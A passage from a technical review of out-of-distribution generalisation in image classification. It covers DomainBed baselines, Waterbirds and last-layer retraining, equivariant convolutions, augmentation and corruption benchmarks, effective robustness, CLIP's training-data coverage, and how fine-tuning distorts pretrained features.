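DomainBed's scores come from ResNet-50 and are now out of date, but its main finding has held up better. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they generated different settings. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) retrained two of the methods. In the older figures it reprints, CORAL led ERM on Terra Incognita 47.6% to 46.1%, but in the new runs it trailed 41.6% to 49.0%. On Office-Home, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. Such changes between runs are larger than most differences between methods.

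Better tuning has also raised the baseline. *ERM++* (2023) keeps DomainBed's procedure and adds refinements to ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes ERM++'s claim to outperform all recent methods on DomainBed, and describes the success of ERM on pooled data as a persistent puzzle. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM, but bases this on earlier comparisons rather than its own tests. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still lists older PACS scores of 85.5% for ERM, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for group DRO, 83.7% for domain-adversarial training and 83.5% for IRM.

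Koh and colleagues' WILDS benchmark uses more realistic changes than a switch from photographs to cartoons. According to Yu and colleagues, its wildlife dataset has 129,809 training images in 182 classes and tests models on images from other camera locations, while its satellite dataset changes both time and region. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* lists WILDS among the benchmarks where researchers have also found ERM hard to beat. The artificial style changes in PACS and DomainNet therefore cannot be the only reason for the disappointing results.

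In some recent work, researchers no longer look for one rule that ignores the domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* argues for using information about the domain to adapt the prediction. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) gives the training domains different weights. In a simulation with nine training domains, its method had the highest mean accuracy of the main methods without privileged information, both for a test domain within the range of the training domains and for one beyond it. The researchers designed the pattern in the simulated data, so this result does not establish a similar gain on photographs.

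### Waterbirds and retraining the last layer

DomainBed measures accuracy on new domains, but a model can score poorly either because its representation lacks a useful feature or because its last layer hardly uses it. Researchers can separate these two problems with Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

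Group DRO suits this dataset because the backgrounds are labelled, so training can give more weight to the rare combinations. But a large network can memorise the training images, which brings the loss to zero in every group and leaves nothing to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. Risk extrapolation and IRM have the same weakness. When the loss is zero in every domain, the variance that risk extrapolation penalises and the slopes that IRM penalises are also zero, whatever features the network uses.

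Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried a simpler remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The background matches the bird's class in only half of such a set, so it doesn't help the new last layer classify the images. The retrained networks' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was comparable to that of group DRO. A last layer can only use what the representation contains, so the ERM network must have learned features that identify the birds but given them too little weight.

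This result means that the network trained on Waterbirds had learned the useful feature despite the spurious one, so a penalty on the whole network was unnecessary. But the remedy requires images with known backgrounds, including enough birds against unusual backgrounds, and a developer preparing for an unknown domain may not have them. It also cannot help if the earlier layers have discarded the useful feature.

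A good arrangement of the representation does not guarantee that it contains the right feature either. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study an objective that spreads the vectors of different classes apart while packing each class into a few dimensions. It maximises

R(all images) − Σ (n_y/n)·R(images of class y),

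where n_y of the n images belong to class y. The coding rate R measures how widely a set of vectors spreads, at a chosen precision. A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds with this objective was right for 57.07% of landbirds on water and 10.90% of waterbirds on land. Together, that makes 46.84%, which is below chance. The network started from random weights and had few training images, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with the background.

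The paper also gives a proof that does not depend on this experiment. Suppose one feature always matches the label, while the background disagrees with the label in a fraction δ of cases. A representation of the background alone falls short of the best possible objective by an amount that shrinks to zero as δ does. For one choice of precision and δ = 1%, the paper's formula gives 0.278 for the background and 0.294 for the perfect feature. If the background disagrees with the label in 99% of test cases, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong 99% of the time.

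Zhou and colleagues also require the same coding solution to be optimal in every training domain. The background-only representation satisfies this requirement exactly, so adding the requirement does not prevent the failure. The proof does not refute IRM's condition, which differs because it compares the best classifiers across domains.

### Are the benchmarks the wrong test?

Defenders of invariance can argue that DomainBed rarely tests the problem the penalties are meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that, in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. They also question whether the datasets are realistic, since a developer who wanted to classify cartoons could label some, and they suggest different hospitals or cities as better domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*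 (2023) adds that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain, which makes it harder to tell how much the training method contributed.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a version of this reply in the original IRM paper. They expect the link between image and label to be fairly stable when people label images by looking at them, which gives ERM a good chance of succeeding. They expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray. ERM's strong scores on annotated photographs are therefore consistent with their theory.

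A second defence of invariance penalties is that tests with three training domains use far fewer than the linear theorems require for images with many environmental features. But this defence also weakens the case for using the penalties in practice, because a developer of a real system may not have enough domains either.

Adding training domains can also remove the need for a penalty. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agrees with the label in 70% of the added pictures, the baseline methods still do much worse in the reversed domain than in the others. When colour agrees in only 20%, the gap between domains is much smaller. This is because, with the reversed domain held out, colour is right for 80% of the training pictures in the first case but only 63%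 in the second. The digit is right for 75%, so ERM favours colour in the first case and the digit in the second. A penalty can improve on ERM only when the domains differ enough to expose the spurious feature and that feature is still the better predictor in the pooled data.

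## Can invariance be built into the network or taught with altered images?

Training penalties rely on differences between domains to identify spurious features. A developer who already knows a nuisance factor, such as the orientation of a slide under a microscope, can deal with it more directly. They can design the network's layers so that its output cannot depend on that factor, or they can use data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random while keeping their labels.

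### Building rotation into the filters

Each filter in a convolutional network is a grid of weights, and its response at a position in the image is the weighted sum of the pixel values there. Shifting the image shifts the map of responses, so convolution is equivariant to translation. It is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges does not respond to vertical ones.

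Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution to other groups of transformations. In a group, any two transformations combine into another member, and every transformation can be undone. One of their groups contains all shifts and quarter turns. For an image f and a filter ψ, the response for a transformation g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y)·ψ(g⁻¹y),

where the sum runs over all pixels y. In practice, the layer applies four copies of each filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels shows the effect:

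1. The patch has a bright top row (1, 1) and a dark bottom row (0, 0). The filter has weights of 1 in its top row and −1 in its bottom row, so its response is 2.
2. The copies turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees give 0, −2 and 0. The full output is (2, 0, −2, 0).
3. After an anticlockwise quarter turn of the patch, the bright pixels form the left column and the output is (0, 2, 0, −2).

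The rotation only permutes the four responses, so the layer is equivariant. Taking the largest response, which is 2 in both cases, makes the output invariant. Over a whole image, rotation permutes the four response maps and also rotates each one. Later layers take all four maps as input, and their filters both rotate and permute. According to the 2023 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems*, a linear layer is equivariant to a group only if it is a group convolution.

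Pooling over rotations too early discards useful information. A network that pools after the first layer can detect two edges but not whether they are parallel or perpendicular. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. A network that pooled over rotations after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, and one that pooled only after the last convolution had 2.28%.

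The training digits were rotated in the same way as the test digits, so this result shows more efficient learning, not OOD generalisation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, augmentation supplied part of the same benefit. Building quarter turns and mirror images into a network cut its error from 9.45% to 6.46% without augmentation, but only from 5.61% to 4.94% when training included flipped and shifted photographs.

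### Why viewpoint and lighting do not fit

A group convolution requires each transformation to be an operation on the image alone. Rotating the image by a quarter turn qualifies because it only rearranges pixels. Turning the photographed car does not qualify, because two cars with identical fronts and different sides give the same frontal image, and no function of that image can produce both side views.

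Lighting raises the same difficulty. A white wall in shade and a grey wall in sunshine can have identical pixels, but they would look different under the same lamp. How a scene would look under new lighting depends on shapes and materials that the photograph does not fully record. A network therefore has to learn about viewpoint and lighting from examples.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

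Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that ordinary convolutional networks are not invariant even to small shifts, though they should be. When ImageNet photographs were shrunk and placed on a black background, moving them by one pixel changed a network's answer for up to 30% of the images. With ordinary crops, in which objects have their usual size, the answer changed for about 5% to 14%.

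The architectural cause is subsampling, or stride. Many layers keep only every second response to save computation. Suppose a detector responds only when a part of an object is exactly centred, and a later layer sums its responses across the image. The table shows a row of seven responses, of which the network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh. The blur spreads each response over its neighbours with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

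| Step | Part at position 4 | Total | Part at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Every second response | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred, then every second response | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Same, with values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Without blurring, the detected part disappears when it moves by one position. By the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, and a sharp response contains high frequencies. Blurring removes these frequencies and makes the totals equal. But the network then applies a non-linear step, such as the threshold in the last row, which can make the totals differ again. In tests by Azulay and Weiss, networks with added blurring still changed their answers for about 15% of shrunken images.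 A network without subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, but this design requires too much computation for large images.

Invariance learned from altered images can fail out of distribution. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on random crops, which include small shifts, learned invariance only for images similar to the training photographs, in which the object is usually large and central. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the networks' answer for the most typical test images, but it did for up to about 30% of the least typical ones.

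Much larger training sets have reduced sensitivity to small shifts but not removed it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, searched for the most harmful one-pixel shift of each image. That shift changed the label for 6.6% of images with DINOv2 and 14.6% with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The representations were less stable. When the researchers used them to find the most similar of 1,300 images, the best match changed for about 40% of images with either model.

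Shifman and Weiss also tested a network designed for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Realistic shifts still changed its best match for about one image in ten. Turning a real camera brings new scenery into view, so the new image can't be computed from the old one alone. They propose choosing a crop by a fixed scoring rule, which usually picks the same part of the scene before and after a shift. For DINOv2, this reduced changed matches from 38% to about 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns a transformer, the type of network behind many recent vision models. The redesigned network's answers were about 99% consistent under cyclic shifts by fractions of a pixel. It was also more robust to realistic shifts than similar models, but needed more computation.

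### Training on simulated nuisances

Augmentation works for any nuisance that a developer can simulate, whether or not it forms a group. Instead of the loss on each original image, training minimises the average loss over random alterations T:

(1/n) Σ E_T[L(yᵢ, f(Txᵢ))].

Training on altered images encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026), a network trained on images rotated by quarter turns scored 91.1 for consistency across rotations. Averaging its weights over several points in training raised this score to 93.0 but left accuracy at about 72%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement.

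Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to test networks on nuisances absent from their training. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet test photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

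CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities and AlexNet is an older network used as a reference. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 overall and 66 in fog, so it made about two-thirds as many errors in fog as AlexNet.

A network can have a lower mCE because it makes fewer errors on clean images, even if corruptions do just as much damage. ResNet-50's error on clean images was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compare how far corruptions raise each network's error above its clean error. By this measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

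If a model is trained on the benchmark's corruptions, the benchmark no longer tests it on new conditions. Such training may also help little with other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on specific corruptions did not generalise to others, and Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that training on one type of blur was not enough for other types.

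AugMix, an augmentation method by Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves the test corruptions out of training. It applies several simple alterations to an image, such as rotations and colour changes, and blends the results into one image. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether such methods work because their alterations happen to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. For instance, overlaid shifted copies of a picture look much like motion blur.

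Mintun and colleagues measured similarity by how an alteration changes a network's representation on average. They sampled many alterations from each augmentation method and defined the method's distance from a corruption as the distance between that corruption and the closest sample. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, shorter distances went with lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, averaged without the AlexNet adjustment.

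| Training images | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Photographs repainted in the style of paintings, plus originals | 52.4% | 55.8% |

AugMix reduced error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C but by only 5.3 points on the new benchmark of dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian's gain fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. The standard network did about equally well on both benchmarks, and robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the gains did not shrink simply because the new benchmark was harder.

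The same experiments support using a broad mixture of alterations. A network trained on a mixture of noise and blur kept a low error on noisy images until almost none of its training images were noisy. Adding alterations unlike the test corruption did little harm as long as similar ones remained. A varied mixture can therefore protect against many corruptions, though a developer cannot know in advance whether it covers those the network will meet.

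### Contrastive learning and what it discards

Contrastive learning uses augmentation without labels. It alters each image twice and trains the network to give the two views similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different images apart. A common loss for image i, called InfoNCE, is

−ln [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ)],

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the vectors of the two views, sim measures their similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all K images in a batch. Suppose K = 3 and τ = 0.5. If the similarity is 1 for views of the same image and 0 otherwise, the loss is about 0.24. A network that gives every image the same vector has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, so this useless form of invariance does not pay.

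von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved when such training works. They divide the factors behind an image into content c, which is the same in both views, and style s, which may change. A representation g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

contains all the information about content and none that depends on style beyond what content itself predicts. Here x and x̃ are the two views, and the entropy H measures how widely the vectors spread. If g depended directly on a style factor, views that differed in that factor would get different vectors and increase the first term. If g dropped part of the content, the vectors could spread more widely and increase H.

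The proof requires that the image determines both content and style, that every style factor sometimes changes, and that g has exactly as many dimensions as the content. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Style may depend on content, as when cows usually stand on grass. But the background counts as style only if the augmentation changes it. If no augmentation replaces grass with sand, grass is content by this definition and the network should keep it.

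Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered objects of seven classes, measuring how well each factor could be predicted from the learned vectors. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction. Guessing would score about 0.14 for class and 0 for the other factors.

| Difference between the views | Class | Object position | Lamp position | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
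| Colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Picture rotated by quarter turns | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Object rotated in 3D and rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

When small crops were the only alteration, the network could match two views by their background colour, and it learned nothing else. Distorting the colours as well removed this shortcut, and the vectors then identified every class. They also still encoded the position of the lamp, which was unrelated to the class, so training separated class from everything else less cleanly than the theory might suggest.

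Altering images can also destroy information that a task needs. Distorting colours removed almost all trace of the background hue, which is useful for naming an object but harmful for telling a red traffic light from a green one. Mirroring, which is harmless for pictures of cows, turns a "keep left" sign into "keep right". In the terms of the earlier theory, the representation becomes invariant but is no longer sufficient. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging and other safety-critical uses.

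### Simulators and generated weather

In the experiment above, rotating the object in 3D preserved the class perfectly, but rotating the picture did not. A simulator can make 3D changes because it stores the shapes, materials and lights behind each image. Domain randomisation uses this to render training scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions, aiming for a range so wide that real images look like one more variation. The simulator also provides exact labels for every pixel. But it varies only what its designers included, so good results on rendered streets do not guarantee good results on real ones.

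A developer can instead start with a labelled photograph of a street, use a generative model to add snow or replace the background, and reuse the labels. Replacing the background could also put a cow somewhere other than grass, which crops and colour changes cannot do. The labels remain correct only if the edit leaves the relevant objects in place. If the model paints over a distant pedestrian while adding fog, the pedestrian's label becomes false.

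*WeatherCity* (2026) reports that editing images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, still produces artefacts and inconsistencies, and that these methods generally lack fine control over how intense the weather is. A developer may therefore be unable to produce the series of images, graded from light to dense fog, that a careful test requires.

Researchers also use generated weather for testing. *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis* (2026) cites Cityscape-Adverse, a 2025 benchmark that uses diffusion-based editing to test programs that label every pixel of a street scene. The findings of Mintun and colleagues suggest that if similar models generate both the training and the test images, a network may improve on the test by adapting to how those models depict snow. Detecting this would require testing on photographs of real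 snow.

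## Does pretraining on very large datasets solve the problem?

Simulated weather covers only the changes a developer thinks of. A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has learned from real fog, snow and unusual backgrounds before a developer adapts it to a task. Such networks lose less accuracy on several out-of-distribution benchmarks than earlier networks, but part of the gain comes from training images that resemble the test images.

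### OOD accuracy usually rises with ordinary accuracy

To judge pretraining, researchers need to know what OOD accuracy to expect without it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared in-distribution and OOD accuracy across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. On many datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training for longer or adding images from the same distribution changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line.

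The line is straightest after a rescaling with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Images of the two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. Under new conditions, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracies

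acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)) and acc_OOD = Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero and

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_ID).

If α/γ = 0.7, models with in-distribution accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% have OOD accuracies of about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%. The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ, but pretraining data may contain information about Δ, in which case a pretrained model can lie above the line.

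D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 whose ordinary accuracies were too similar for the line to predict which copy would be more robust, so their results do not contradict this pattern.

There are exceptions, however. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on tissue images from a hospital not in the training data. For small photographs with added random noise, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theoretical model predicts.

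Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features together can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. One possible reason is that a network can fit mislabelled images only by using irrelevant details. Relying on these details may do little harm on ordinary test images but cause errors when the details change.

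### Measuring robustness beyond the line

If OOD accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy, a higher OOD score does not prove that a training method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under new conditions, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 68% for A and 80% for B, A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −4. B is still slightly more accurate under the new conditions.

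Effective robustness alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a model. On groups of nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frame by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions rarely carried over to natural changes. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A large dataset did not always help, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

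### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, had much higher effective robustness. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One network turns the image into a vector v and another turns the text into a vector μ. As Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, training uses the contrastive loss from the previous section, with a caption in place of the second view. The loss applies both from image to text and from text to image.

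CLIP can then classify images without training on labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification:

1. The developer writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel".
2. The text network computes a vector μ_c for each class c.
3. The image network computes v, and the probability of class c is exp(cos(v, μ_c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, μⱼ)/τ), where τ is a learned constant.

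If the similarities are 0.30 for "cow" and 0.25 for "camel" and τ is 0.01, the probability of "cow" is about 99.3%.

Researchers tested CLIP on several variants of ImageNet. The table gives scores for a small version of the original CLIP, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report them in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test set | Images | CLIP, % correct |
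|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary test photographs | 63.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | A new collection made by a similar procedure | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | 69.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 31.4 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 44.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes and ObjectNet overlaps with 113. The advantage is clearest on sketches. An ImageNet-trained model with 68% accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 42.3% despite being less accurate on photographs, so its effective robustness was at least 28 points. Later models have higher scores.

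Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the choice of reference test. CLIP was not trained specifically on ImageNet, so the ImageNet test set is not "in-distribution" for it in the usual sense. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied ImageNet networks to the CIFAR-10 dataset without further training. These networks lost less accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 test set and a newer version than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. This suggests that some of the usual drop occurs because networks adapt to the particular dataset they are trained on.

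### Data, captions or training objective?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways that could explain its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

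To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Using the same images, they trained some networks on these texts with CLIP's method and others on the usual class labels. At a given accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, both kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy on shifted images, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The captions did not add robustness, at least for fairly weak models. The best caption-trained network classified only 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

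In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the images diverse but used almost no language. They pretrained a network on nearly 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet, % correct | Average OOD, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
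| Images only, then class names | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness, so the loss function does not explain the difference. The choice of texts used in testing did not explain it either. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the number of images randomly drawn from the same distribution only moves a model along the line.

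Fang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments do not show which aspect of diversity matters, and the models in the controlled comparisons were much less accurate than CLIP.

### Generalisation or coverage?

A network trained on many sketches can recognise another sketch without any special ability to generalise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2023 that LAION-400M, which researchers often use in place of OpenAI's private data, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. They also found that a CLIP model's accuracy on a sketch depended on how similar the closest training image was. Accuracy was 35% for sketches without a close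 match and up to 69% for duplicated ones.

This correlation does not prove that the similar images caused the high score, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed images and retrained:

1. They reduced LAION to about 200 million images by deleting duplicates and added the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image.
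3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

| Training images | Number removed | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without those similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without those similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

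Removing training images similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by only 5.4 points. Its accuracy was still about 30 points above the 14% expected from a model trained on ImageNet. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the remaining data still contained millions of sketches and paintings. A sketch of a dog might be gone, for example, while sketches of cats remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore removed these styles entirely. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the dataset. "Renditions" included sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, or about 16 million,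 compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. After images similar to the six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining LAION images were renditions, or about 12 million.

The researchers then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that their classifier had identified as natural. This model did much worse on renditions than the usual CLIP. They conclude that a significant part of CLIP's performance comes from having images from the test domain in its training data, and that web-scale training creates only the "illusion" of OOD generalisation. In the labelled validation and test samples, between 2% and 5% of the images that the classifier called natural were not. But any renditions left in the training set would help the model on the test, so they cannot explain its poor result.

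The two studies are compatible if style and object correspond to the two factors in the earlier grid experiments. Removing sketches that resemble the test images leaves other combinations of style and object in the training data, and CLIP can handle many of the missing combinations. Removing all renditions removes an entire value of the style factor, so the network has no examples from which to learn how a drawing differs from a photograph. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already suggested recombination of styles and objects as a possible explanation, but they did not test it.

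The evidence that CLIP does well because its training data included similar images is therefore strong for artistic styles but weaker for other changes. LAION's images were not noticeably more similar to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were, and removing the most similar images from the training data barely changed accuracy on ObjectNet. The 2024 experiment removed renditions, so it does not show how much CLIP depends on having seen unusual viewpoints or backgrounds.

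### How fine-tuning can destroy robustness

Most developers adapt a pretrained network to their own task by fine-tuning it on their own labelled images, as with many street-scene models. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on images like those in the new training set, but it can remove much of the robustness gained from pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues (2021), cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness decreases almost steadily during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also warn in their survey that fine-tuning with too few images can disturb the match between image and text vectors.

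Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning often begins with a new, untrained last layer. The errors of this layer change the earlier layers too, but mainly in the directions that occur in the fine-tuning images. A network with three weights shows the effect:

1. The representation is z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures a cow's shape in photographs and x₂ measures it in sketches. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a cow has the same representation in both styles.
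2. The last layer outputs w·z, and the correct output for a cow is 1. Setting w = 1 would therefore work for both styles.
3. The developer starts with w = 0 and fine-tunes all the weights on photographs, for which x₂ = 0. Gradient descent with very small steps changes w and b₁ but keeps b₁² − w² at its initial value of 1. It stops when w·b₁ = 1, with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and w ≈ 0.79.
4. The weight b₂ is still 1, because no sketch appeared in training. The output is now correct for a photograph of a cow but only 0.79 for a sketch.

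The training error is zero, but the representation is no longer invariant to style. Kumar and colleagues propose training the last layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first stage sets w to 1 and leaves no error, so fine-tuning does not distort b₁. In a real network, some error usually remains, so this order reduces the distortion but may not prevent it.

WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman and colleagues (2021) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, instead averages the network's weights before and after fine-tuning:

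θ = (1 − a)·θ_pretrained + a·θ_fine-tuned.

Setting a = 0 gives the original network, and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Intermediate values can keep much of the new accuracy while restoring some of the lost robustness. Fine-tuned weights often stay close enough to the original ones for averaging to work, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually fail. Finding the best value of a for new conditions requires images from those conditions.

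Fine-tuning does not always affect robustness in the same way. Miller and colleagues plotted networks' out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. On satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained only on satellite images. On camera-trap images, the pretrained networks followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but matter less for satellite images, which are all taken from above.

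### Harder tests for web-trained models

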